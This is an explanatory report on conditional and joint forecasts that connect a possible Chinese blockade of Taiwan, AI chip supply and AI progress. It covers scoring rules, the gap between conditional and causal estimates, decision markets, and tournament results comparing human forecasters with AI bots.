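# Conditional Forecasts Linking Geopolitical Events to AI Progress: How Accurate and Coherent They Are, and How to Build Them

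## What conditional and joint forecasts are, and how they are scored

A conditional forecast is a probability for one event assuming that another happens, such as the chance that a harvest fails if the rains come late. An unconditional forecast makes no such assumption. A joint forecast gives a probability for every combination of the two events' outcomes. Most people make conditional forecasts without noticing. amanda@ought's *Possible Worlds Series*, which introduced a set of paired forecasting questions from the research group Ought, points out that every decision involves one, because anybody who buys a stock or moves an office has some idea of what will follow.

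Forecasts that link geopolitics to artificial intelligence (AI) estimate whether events such as a war or an embargo would delay or hasten the arrival of powerful AI. Taiwan is the clearest case, and it involves three events, each with a deadline. C is a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan. S is a large and lasting fall in the world's output of AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models. A is the arrival of AI at a stated capability threshold, a precisely defined level of performance. The suspected link runs from C through S to A, because a conflict would stop chip production, and with fewer chips AI developers would take longer to reach the threshold.

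Taiwan matters here because the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). These include the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design. Huawei, a Chinese firm with a separate supply chain, accounted for only about 6% of chips in 2025. Factories abroad have not yet removed the dependence on Taiwan. TSMC's Arizona plant makes silicon for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in volume, but all of it still goes to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout chips built in America*. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, Sherry Hsiao doubts that American production will grow fast enough to make a meaningful difference. A blockade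 could stop Taiwan's factories without damaging them. The Washington think tank CSIS ran 26 war games of a blockade and concluded that Taiwan's electricity production might drop to 20% of its earlier level, at which point all manufacturing would cease, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan's electricity, war game warns* (2025).

All three events need more precise definitions before anyone can forecast them. CSIS's *Report Launch* describes a blockade as an attempt by Chinese forces to physically stop merchant ships going to Taiwan, and C uses the word in that sense. It is unclear whether this includes a "quarantine", in which China's coast guard stops ships in the name of law enforcement. The mildest blockade in the war games was roughly this sort of coast-guard operation, but elsewhere CSIS distinguishes quarantines from blockades, and it found experts more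 sceptical that the United States and its allies would intervene against a quarantine. A forecaster who counts quarantines as C is therefore forecasting a broader and, on average, milder event, which changes both the probability of C and the probability of A given C.

S means an actual fall in output below its earlier level, by a stated amount and for a stated number of quarters. Falling short of the trend is not enough. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing capacity that new AI chips add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, so output that stayed flat for nine months would end at half its expected level. A needs a threshold that a stranger could check, such as a score on a named test rather than "human-level AI".

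### The arithmetic

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of event C at 5%, the chance of event A if C happens at 30%, and the chance of A if C does not happen at 50%. The first is an unconditional forecast, or marginal probability. The other two are conditional forecasts, written P(A\|C) and P(A\|not C). Together, the three determine the joint distribution of A and C. The chance that both happen is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, and the chances of the other three combinations are calculated the same way.

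| | A happens | A does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| C happens | 1.5% | 3.5% | 5% |
| C does not happen | 47.5% | 47.5% | 95% |
| Total | 49% | 51% | 100% |

To get the conditional forecast from the table, divide the 1.5 points in the top row that go with A by the row's total of 5. The chance of A given C is therefore 30%. The chance of C given A is much lower, at 1.5 / 49, or about 3%.

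The 49% in the bottom row illustrates the law of total probability. An unconditional forecast must equal the average of the conditional ones, weighted by the chance of each condition:

P(A) = 0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.49

A set of forecasts is coherent if it follows the rules of probability, which here means that a single table could produce all of them. If someone gave the three numbers above and then put A at 40% overall, their forecasts would be incoherent, because 40% would require C to have a 50% chance. Coherent forecasts can still all be inaccurate.

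It is also a weak check when the condition is unlikely. Doubling P(A\|C) from 30% to 60% moves the overall chance of A only from 49% to 50.5%. Even an excellent unconditional forecast of when AI will reach some threshold therefore barely constrains the forecast for a world with a blockade, so someone has to ask for the conditional probability directly. With S added, the three yes-or-no events have eight combinations, and a forecaster needs seven separate numbers to cover them.

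### How a conditional question resolves

Metaculus (2023), a website on which thousands of people submit probabilities for future events, introduced a standard format for such questions in February 2023, the conditional pair. A pair joins two ordinary yes-or-no questions. The parent question is the condition and the child question is the outcome, and forecasters give two probabilities for the child, one in case the parent resolves yes and one in case it resolves no. An early example concerned Google's owner, Alphabet, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing. If Bing reached 5% of the search market by March 2024, the community thought it 56% likely that Alphabet's market value would drop below $1 trillion; if Bing did not, 44%. A gap like this is not yet an estimate of what Bing's success would cause, since some third factor may move both. (Metaculus later let the child question be a number instead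 of a yes or no, as *Metaculus Introduces Conditional Continuous Questions* explains, but the parent must still be yes-or-no.)

If Bing falls short and Alphabet's value drops anyway, Metaculus scores the 44% like any other forecast of an event that happened. It annuls the 56%, meaning it cancels that forecast without scoring it.

Annulling the question "If C, will A happen?" when C doesn't occur gives forecasters a reason to report the probability of A given C, which is 30% for the forecaster in the table. The alternatives reward a different answer. If the organisers resolved the question as no whenever C failed to occur, a yes would require both C and A, and this forecaster's best answer would be 1.5%. If they resolved it as yes whenever C failed to occur, the best answer would be 96.5%.

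Metaculus also asks about the parent and the child as separate questions, so each pair comes with four forecasts. Three would be enough, and the fourth can be used to check whether the forecasts are coherent. The four don't have to agree. Metaculus publishes medians or weighted aggregates of many people's answers, and it warns that these may not sum to 100% within a group of related questions, even when only one of the outcomes can happen.

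### Brier and logarithmic scores

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The standard requirement, given in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), is that the rule be proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a natural-looking rule that fails this requirement, in which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. Someone who believes that a fair die has a 17% chance of showing a six expects 0.72 points for reporting 17% but 0.80 for reporting 5%, so the rule rewards reporting probabilities more extreme than one's beliefs.

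The two proper scoring rules used most in practice are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, or log score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. A forecast of 30% scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 1.20 or 0.36. Lower is better for both scores as defined here, although Metaculus reverses the sign of the log score. Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses log scores, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025).

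The Brier score is proper, meaning that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 30% chance, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 for reporting 30%, and 0.25 for reporting 10% or 50%. Under the log score, her expected penalty is 0.61 for reporting 30%, 0.76 for 10% and 0.69 for 50%.

The log and Brier scores differ most at extreme probabilities. The Brier penalty on a single yes-or-no question never exceeds 1, while the log penalty is infinite if the forecaster gave 0% to the outcome that occurred. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves a log score by about 0.009 if she is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) counts the severity of log penalties as a drawback, because a forecaster's total may never recover from one very bad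 guess. Metaculus limits the penalty by accepting only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions.

Proper scores also punish incoherence. Predd and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. Suppose somebody gives C a 5% chance and "C and A" a 10% chance, which is impossible, since the second event is a part of the first. A rival who says 7.5% for both has a lower total Brier penalty in every case:

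| What happens | 5% and 10% (incoherent) | 7.5% and 7.5% (coherent) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.0125 | 0.0113 |
| C without A | 0.9125 | 0.8613 |
| C and A | 1.7125 | 1.7113 |

Two of the three margins are tiny, but the forecaster has given them away for nothing.

### Scoring a joint forecast

The log score has a property that suits joint forecasts. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* states it for independent events: two separate forecasts earn the same total as a single forecast of the combination. The same holds for events that depend on each other, provided that the second forecast is conditional on the first. The probability of C and A together is P(C) × P(A\|C), and a logarithm turns a product into a sum:

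−ln P(C and A) = −ln P(C) − ln P(A\|C)

The penalty for the joint forecast is the penalty for the condition plus the penalty for the outcome given the condition. Suppose the blockade happens and AI misses the threshold. With the numbers in the first table, the joint forecast for this combination is 3.5%, so the penalty is about 3.4. About 3.0 of that comes from the low probability given to the blockade, and only 0.4 from the forecast of AI progress under a blockade. If the chain includes S, the joint penalty is the sum of the penalties for C, for S given C, and for A given C and S.

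If instead there is no blockade and AI reaches the threshold, the penalty is 0.05 for the condition plus 0.69 for the 50% forecast, or 0.74 in total. The forecaster's 30% for A given C does not affect this score, which would be the same if she had written 3% or 93%. A log score applied to the full joint forecast therefore ignores the branch that did not happen, just as Metaculus's annulment rule does.

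A Brier score over the four combinations does not split in this way. Organisers who prefer the Brier score can still apply it to the marginal and conditional forecasts separately and add the results. Dawid and Musio (2014) show in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* that such a sum of proper scores is itself a proper score for the joint forecast.

### Why evidence is scarce

All of this works on paper for any number of questions. The difficulty is getting enough of them to resolve. Suppose that a forecaster keeps saying 50% for outcomes under unlikely conditions, when the true frequency is 30%. The number of resolved cases that it takes to expose the error follows from a standard formula in the handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST's *Sample sizes required*:

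N ≥ [ (z₁ √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂ √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Here p₀ is the claimed 50% and p₁ the true 30%. For a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which is an 80% chance of catching a real error of this size, z₂ is 0.84. The result is 46.6, so 47 cases. (A correction that NIST also gives would add five.)

But a case can be scored only if its condition happens. If each condition has a 5% chance, getting 47 resolved cases takes an average of 47 / 0.05 = 940 conditional pairs. And 20 percentage points is a large error. Detecting a smaller one, such as a claimed 40% when the true probability is 30%, takes 182 resolved cases by the same formula, or an average of 3,640 pairs.

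Those pairs also have to be independent. 940 questions about Taiwan would not be, because one blockade, or its absence, would settle the condition in all of them. The pairs would have to span many unrelated conflicts, laws and inventions. They would then measure how well people forecast under unlikely conditions in general, but would not show whether 30% was the right number for Taiwan.

Telling which of two forecasters is more skilled is hard even with ordinary questions. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* (Bosse, 2023) simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always reports the true probability, and others whose reports contained random noise. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard significance test detected the difference less than half the time. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who was off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat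 the perfect one about 24% of the time. All the simulated questions were independent and all of them resolved, whereas only one question in each conditional pair can resolve.

Long waits for resolution make matters worse. One of the first pairs on Metaculus was about whether the United States would go to war with China by 2035 if China's GDP overtook America's by 2030. It might take seven years for the parent to resolve "no" and twelve for the child, by which time many of the original forecasters will have lost interest. *Scoring Rules* notes that rewarding forecasters with profits instead of scores discourages forecasting on long-term questions.

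Scoring also depends on clear wording. Metaculus compares resolution criteria, the text that settles what counts as a yes, to a legal contract. If two careful readers interpret the criteria differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the combined forecast will mix answers to two different questions. A conditional pair can be ambiguous in two places, because both the parent and the child need clear criteria. If China's coast guard turned back half the ships bound for Taiwan and nobody could agree whether that was a blockade, neither branch could be scored.

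Finally, forecasters have little reason to work hard on the unlikely branch. Under a proper score, reporting their true beliefs still gives the best expected score, but the expected penalty for an error shrinks in proportion to the chance of the condition. On an ordinary question, saying 50% when one believes 30% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04. On a branch with a 5% chance of being scored, the same error worsens it by 0.002. An hour of research that would sharpen either branch equally therefore improves the expected score nineteen times as much on the 95% "no blockade" branch, so a forecaster who cares about her score will spend it there.

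## Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Suppose the forecaster spent that hour on the blockade branch anyway, and her 30% was exactly right. She would know how likely AI was to reach the threshold once news of a blockade came in, but not how much a blockade slows AI down. She could not infer that from the 20-point gap between her two branches.

A conditional forecast estimates P(A\|C), the chance of A among all the futures in which C happens, for whatever reason. A causal estimate needs the interventional conditional, P(A\|do(C)), which is the chance of A if somebody brought C about from outside and left its usual causes as they were. The blog post *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) gives the example of vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels. But they are also richer, thinner and less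 likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself might reduce the risk a little. A life insurer can use the 56% figure, but someone deciding whether to take supplements needs to know the effect of the vitamin itself.

Coherence doesn't help here, because the same joint distribution of A and C is compatible with a large effect, a small one or none.

### How the two come apart

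One reason is a common cause, a third factor that influences both events. Intense rivalry between the United States and China could make a blockade more likely and also lead both governments to spend more on AI. A blockade would then be evidence of high AI spending, so P(A\|C) would be higher than P(A\|do(C)), and the conditional forecasts would understate the damage.

AI progress may also change the chance of conflict. If Beijing expected an American company to reach the threshold soon, it might blockade Taiwan to delay that company. Blockades would then happen mostly in futures where AI was already close to the threshold, and P(A\|C) could be high even if every blockade slowed AI down. (A strong AI lead might instead deter an attack, which would lower P(A\|C).) The same blogger's earlier post, *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), describes a climate treaty that has no effect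 but that voters demand once emissions have risen, so the treaty is correlated with higher emissions without causing them.

Finally, news of an event carries information about its timing and the people behind it. For example, a forecaster might be asked, "If China blockades Taiwan by the end of 2031, will AI reach the threshold by the end of 2032?" If the blockade began in December 2031, AI developers would have had years of normal chip supply and might already have reached the threshold. The conditional forecast averages over all possible starting dates, so it does not estimate the effect of a blockade next month.

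Dynomight cites a play-money market from 2022 on whether anyone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year. The market put the chance at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and the law of total probability implies a chance of 5.4% if it did not. These prices fit the view that a no-fly zone would lead to clashes between NATO and Russian aircraft, but they also fit the view that leaders willing to declare one would be willing to take other risks, such as sending tanks.

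### An invented embargo

Some made-up numbers show how large the difference can be. Let R be intense rivalry between the United States and China, with a probability of 40%. X is a full American embargo on AI chip sales to China, which has a 25% chance if rivalry is intense and a one-in-twelve chance if not. Y is the arrival of AI at some threshold by some deadline, and its chance depends on both:

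| | Embargo | No embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 60% | 80% |
| No intense rivalry | 40% | 62% |

The embargo lowers the chance of Y by 20 points in the first row and 22 in the second.

The overall chance of an embargo is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 1/12, or 15%, and 10 of those 15 points come from futures with intense rivalry. Learning of an embargo therefore raises the probability of intense rivalry from 40% to 67%. Learning that there was no embargo lowers it to 35%. The conditional forecasts use these updated weights:

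P(Y\|X) = 0.667 × 0.60 + 0.333 × 0.40 = 0.533

P(Y\|not X) = 0.353 × 0.80 + 0.647 × 0.62 = 0.684

If somebody imposed the embargo from outside, it would reveal nothing about rivalry, and the weights would stay at 0.4 and 0.6:

P(Y\|do(X)) = 0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.48

P(Y\|do(not X)) = 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.62 = 0.692

The conditional forecasts differ by 15 points and the interventional ones by 21, so treating the 15-point gap as the effect of the embargo would understate that effect by more than a quarter.

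The error can also reverse the sign of the apparent effect. Suppose the embargo had no effect, so that the chance of Y was 80% under intense rivalry and 62% otherwise, with or without the embargo. The conditional forecasts would still be 74% with an embargo and 68% without, which would wrongly suggest that cutting off chip sales speeds up AI.

Which kind of forecast is better depends on its use. An investor who learns from the news that an embargo has been imposed should use 53%, because the embargo is evidence about rivalry. An adviser who has to recommend for or against an embargo should compare 48% with 69%. If she already knows how intense the rivalry is, she should instead compare the two numbers in the relevant row of the table.

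### Governing by conditional markets

The fullest argument about this difference concerns betting markets. In *Conditional Markets*, a set of slides from 2002, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed using markets to advise on whether the United States should move troops, by comparing the market's probability of war if the troops moved with the probability if they did not. Such markets usually return traders' money if the condition fails, much as Metaculus annuls a forecast. Hanson also applied the idea to government, in a system he called futarchy. Voters would choose a measure of national welfare, markets would estimate it under each proposed policy, and the government would adopt the policy the markets favoured.

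If the prices are conditional probabilities, though, futarchy has the vitamin D problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post by Anders_H, illustrates this with a story about North Korea and an American presidential election. Dynomight argues that even a binding promise to follow the market would not solve the problem. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. Nobody knows which yet. When betting closes, the organisers will flip the coin with the higher price, pay a dollar per contract if it lands heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

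Anyone choosing now should pick coin A. But a trader who buys coin B at 90 cents makes 10 cents if it is the all-heads coin. If it is the all-tails coin, other traders will probably find out and sell, the organisers will flip coin A, and she'll get her 90 cents back. So she is willing to pay far more than the 59 cents she thinks coin B is worth. Bolton Bailey ran this contest on the betting site Manifold, with coin B's type to be revealed a day before the close. Traders bid coin B up to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* (2025).

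Dynomight also proved that changing the payouts cannot fix this as long as the organisers refund every bet when the final price falls below some cutoff. Two traders might agree on how likely the price is to end above the cutoff and on what would happen in those cases, and disagree only about how the policy would turn out if the price ends below it. Bets are refunded in those cases, so both traders expect the same payout from any bet and would pay the same price, even though they disagree about how good the policy is overall.

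### Asking just before the decision

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025), Hanson agrees that the coin prices are badly biased, but replies that the bias arises only if traders set a price, then new information comes out, and then somebody decides. To remove the middle step, he proposes that decision-makers announce when they will decide and that people with access to their information be free to trade. If nobody knows when the decision will come, organisers can open a market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options.

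This works in the embargo example. If traders learned how intense the rivalry was before they set the final prices, the prices would be either 60% and 80% or 40% and 62%, and either pair gives the correct effect. But officials must trade on what they know or publish it, which is a lot to ask in matters of war. The estimate also comes too late for anyone planning years ahead.

Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* examines how often the bias would matter if nobody took these precautions. In its example, a company's board is deciding whether to dismiss the chief executive. The board knows exactly what each choice would do to the share price, while traders know only the range of possibilities. Hanson finds one pattern of possibilities in which the prices favour the wrong choice, but says the problem is rare across many other patterns.

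*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes this, arguing that the bias survives even when the market itself makes the decision. Its main example is a proposal to build a half-billion-dollar bronze bull in Times Square, which would make the country slightly poorer. If traders believe that markets approve such projects only when the economy is strong, they will pay more for "welfare if approved" because approval would indicate a strong economy. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 0.5 higher in good times, and the market approves the bull 60% of the time in good times and 40% in bad. The conditional gap is then 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1 in favour of the bull, plus the bull's own effect on welfare, so the market would approve it even if it reduced welfare by 0.09.

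The mathematics is right, but the 60% is an assumption. It holds only if traders share a belief about what approval signals and approval reveals something they don't already know. The post acknowledges that the bias shrinks when everyone is well informed and that its real-world evidence is circumstantial.

### Deciding at random

Random decisions break the link between a policy and its usual causes, which is why medicine relies on randomised trials. Decision markets also need them to get honest forecasts. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two developers the market thinks more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A 60% and developer B 80%, but an expert believes the right numbers are 70% and 80%. If she is honest, the manager hires B and she earns nothing, because B's number was already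 right and A's is never scored. If she instead pushes B's number below 70%, the manager hires A and she earns a reward for improving A's forecast.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule removes this temptation from a market whose organiser always picks the option that looks best. (With only one expert, a suitable rule can at least induce her to reveal the best option.) Chen and colleagues generalised the result, showing that a rule can always make honesty the uniquely best policy if and only if every option keeps some chance of being chosen, whatever the experts report. If two experts disagree only about an option that has no chance of being chosen, any given report earns both the same expected score, so no rule can make each of them strictly prefer her own honest answer. The theorem assumes that experts consider only the score for their current prediction, so it does not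 rule out a trader bluffing early to profit later.

When every option has a chance of being chosen, the organiser can stop experts from gaining by steering the decision if each score is divided by the probability of the option chosen. If an option with a 1% chance is chosen, the score for a forecast about it is multiplied by 100. But the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as that chance approaches zero. If the largest undivided payment is $10,000 and the budget is $1 million, every option needs at least a 1% chance, including the terrible ones. Chen and colleagues doubt that a manager would keep a promise to give terrible options a real chance, and *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes making decisions by market as a hard problem.

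Another scheme lets bets count only when the decision is made at random. In dynomight's version, the organiser rolls a twenty-sided die. If it lands on 20, the bets count and a coin toss decides. Otherwise everyone gets a refund and the organiser can use the prices however she likes. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes letting the bets count only 0.1% of the time, which makes bad random choices very rare but gives traders little reason to do research. To attract traders, an organiser who would normally put up $10,000 would have to put up $10 million. The post estimates that an insurer would bear this risk for about $10,010, although several commenters objected that money tied up in such bets could earn interest elsewhere. Wang (2020), in *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules*, describes a similar insurance mechanism for randomised markets.

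Manipulating prices also costs little when bets rarely count. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes a contractor who bids up the price of "welfare if we get the contract". If bets count 1% of the time, and officials follow the higher price in 80% of the remaining cases, the contractor wins the contract because of the higher price in 79% of all cases and risks its money in only 0.5%. It could therefore afford to stake almost 160 times the contract's value. Defenders answer that the larger subsidies also increase the reward for betting against such a contractor.

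Making a few decisions at random does little to remove the bias if forecasts also resolve on the other decisions. Suppose the United States decided on the embargo by coin toss 5% of the time, and forecasts resolved whether or not the decision was random. The conditional gap in the invented example would rise only from 15.0 to 15.8 points, when the true effect is 21.2. Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a less disruptive method, rejecting at random 5% of the changes that the government would otherwise have adopted. In the example, AI would reach the threshold 74% of the time after an embargo was called off in this way, compared with 53% after one went ahead. That 21-point gap is the true average effect in the circumstances where governments impose embargoes. But as a reader of the post implied, the market would need a question specifically about random rejections.

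*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) avoids randomness altogether by scoring experts on observable proxies for each option's consequences, so the decision-maker can always choose the best option. The forecasts are useful only to the extent that the proxies track those consequences.

### Events that nobody can randomise

A coin toss requires the decision-maker's cooperation. No forecaster can get Beijing to decide on a blockade that way, and dynomight hopes that NATO would not decide on a no-fly zone that way. Hanson's advice to ask at the last moment is no easier to follow, since a government planning a blockade has good reason to hide the date. The objection to reading conditional probabilities as effects therefore still holds for geopolitical forecasts made years ahead. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as long as people treat their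 prices like observational statistics.

Forecasters who cannot run a trial can still use statisticians' other remedies. One is to put the condition well before the outcome, for example by asking about AI in 2032 if a blockade begins next month. This largely rules out reverse causation and fixes when the blockade begins, but a common cause could still affect both the blockade and AI progress. Hanson has also suggested markets that count only if an election is nearly tied, because the winner is then close to random, but few blockades depend on chance in a similar way.

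Forecasters can also control for a common cause by filling in all four cells of a table like the one for the embargo and then weighting both columns by the same 40% and 60%. dynomight dislikes this method because it works only if forecasters include every common cause and nothing that the condition itself affects. For example, the table should include rivalry but not the supply of chips in China, because an embargo has its effect by reducing that supply, and holding it fixed would hide the effect. It is also hard to define "intense rivalry" so that two people would classify the same year the same way.

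Researchers can also ask for the interventional forecast directly: "If the United States imposed a full embargo tomorrow, for reasons unrelated to its rivalry with China, would AI reach the threshold by 2032?" This is the question a policymaker cares about, but real events will almost certainly never settle it, so researchers can't apply any of the scoring rules. They can check such answers against known ones only in simulated worlds, where they can impose the embargo themselves.

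## What forecasting tournaments show

Organisers of forecasting tournaments can score thousands of people on real events, though they cannot impose an embargo either. Most of their findings concern unconditional forecasts.

### Single questions

The best-known tournament began in 2010, when IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, had teams compete to find the best ways of collecting and combining geopolitical forecasts. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They trained their volunteers, grouped them into teams and adjusted the combined forecasts statistically. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the resulting forecasts were more accurate than those of professional analysts with access to classified information.

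Martin reanalysed 694,442 of the project's forecasts, which 9,480 people made on 303 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Serbia would officially become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Martin's baseline averaged the most recent 72% of forecasts on a question, with more weight for people who had been accurate before and who updated often. In random comparisons between a question that resolved yes and one that resolved no, the baseline gave the higher probability to the one that resolved yes 98.5% of the time. That is impressive, but people made some of these forecasts only a day before the question closed, and none more than 549 days before. The figure also measures only ranking, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged.

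The last step in Martin's baseline pushes each average away from 50%, such as from 70% to 78%. This often helps, because averages of many people's answers tend to be too close to 50%. But it adjusts each question separately, which can make coherent forecasts incoherent. Suppose a condition has a 30% chance, and an outcome has a 90% chance if the condition holds and a 40% chance if it doesn't. The outcome's overall chance is then 55%. The adjustment raises the 55% to 57%, but it changes the other three numbers to 22%, 96% and 35%, which together imply an overall chance of 49%.

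Since 2024, Metaculus has also run contests between professional forecasters, whom it picks for their track records, and AI forecasting systems, or bots. In the summer 2026 round of this contest, FutureEval, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A year earlier the gap was about 20 points:

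| Round | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap has a p-value of 0.935, meaning that two equally good teams would end up at least this far apart about 94% of the time. The p-value implies a standard error of roughly 3 points, so either team could still be ahead by as much as 6 points, but a gap of 20 is no longer plausible.

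The best individual people still did better than the best individual bots. When Wilson ranked people and bots on one leaderboard, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points.

Bots did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, while the best human had 621, and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished first and second when the contest ended in September, the first time an AI had won, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026). The leaders are specialised systems from forecasting companies. In the spring Cup, one such system came third, while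 a bot that combined a general-purpose Claude model with a news search service came 33rd of 1,130, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

The best AI systems have probably caught up with superforecasters, people selected for top accuracy in earlier tournaments, on ForecastBench, a standing test of AI forecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, July 2026). But on many ForecastBench questions, entrants can see a prediction market's current price. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 entrants scored worse than the price they were shown, and none demonstrably beat it. Parity on these questions therefore may not extend to questions such as "If China blockades Taiwan, will AI reach the threshold by 2032?", where there may be no good price to copy.

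Most of these contests also cover short periods. All questions in the spring FutureEval round were about events between January and May 2026, and Metaculus gives Tesla's first-quarter deliveries as a typical example. Being good at forecasting deliveries three months ahead may not make someone good at forecasting a war nine years ahead.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested models on the first days of the 2026 Middle East conflict, which began after the models' training data ended. It gave the models only the news available at each of 11 moments, such as the halt in Qatar's energy production, and asked what would follow. Across 42 checkable questions, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on ambiguous politics with many actors. If the same holds for Taiwan, a model's estimate of how far chip output would fall in a blockade deserves more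 trust than its estimate of whether Beijing would order one. But the study covered only one war, and it was meant more to examine the models' reasoning than to rank their accuracy.

### Conditional questions

Far less is known about conditional forecasts. The Good Judgment Project asked some conditional questions, but Martin left them out of the analysis, along with every question the organisers voided. The 98.5% figure therefore applies only to unconditional forecasts.

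Metaculus later ran a tournament devoted to the format, the Conditional Cup, from October 2023 to the end of 2024, with one new pair a week and about 60 planned in total. The tournament's page, Metaculus' *Conditional Cup* (2023), says that the winner would become the site's "first champion of conditional forecasting", but it gives no scores. A ranking would identify the best conditional forecasters, but it would not show whether conditions make forecasting harder. That would require comparing the same people's accuracy on similar questions with and without a condition. And if a fifth of the conditions came true, 60 pairs would yield only 12 scored forecasts for the "if yes" branch.

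The Forecasting Research Institute made roughly this comparison for AI systems about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. The models seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. Current models are much stronger, and the institute is working on a new benchmark. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse at conditional forecasts than top superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with the average smart person. Three forecasting companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, already sell conditional forecasts as a feature, although nobody has yet properly measured how well current systems make them.

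### Questions about Taiwan, chips and AI

Metaculus' *The Taiwan Tinderbox* (2024), a question series that opened in March 2024, is the closest match to the subject of this report. It covers tensions between the United States and China, nuclear risk and the supply of advanced AI chips. Metaculus wrote the questions with advice from experts on nuclear security and AI governance. The series runs until 2050 and offers no prize money.

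In June 2026, Metaculus' *Chinese Cyberattack on Taiwan Grid by 2030?* put the chance that Taiwan would lose semiconductor wafers to an attack at 10% if China launched a cyberattack on the island's electricity grid by 2030, and at 1.1% if it didn't. Only 12 people had answered. A cyberattack could be the start of a larger assault, so the ninefold difference is not the effect of the cyberattack alone.

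A second pair with the same outcome had even less participation. In Metaculus' *Five US Corps. in China's UEL?*, the condition was China putting five American corporations on its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign companies. Two people forecast the wafer losses, giving them a 5% chance if China did this and 4% if it didn't. The condition came true, so Metaculus annulled the 4% branch. The 5% forecast has yet to resolve.

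Questions with only one branch have attracted more forecasters. In October 2024, 1,260 forecasters on Metaculus' *If China invades Taiwan before 2035, will the US respond* (2022) gave a 65% chance that the United States would respond with military force if China invaded Taiwan before 2035. A month later, 140 forecasters on Matthew_Barnett's *If China launches an invasion of Taiwan before 2035* gave a 71% chance that China would attack the United States if China invaded Taiwan and the United States intervened. Multiplying the two gives a 46% chance that an invasion would lead to both an American intervention and a Chinese attack on the United States.

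These larger crowds offer a rough check on the small ones. In December 2024, 222 forecasters on Metaculus' *If China launches a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2035* gave China a 66% chance of controlling Taiwan within three years of an invasion. In July 2026, ten forecasters on a conditional pair, Metaculus' *Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, gave China a 70% chance of controlling half of Taiwan by 2050 if it invaded, and 11% if it did not. The two estimates for an invasion are similar, though they need not match exactly because the deadlines differ.

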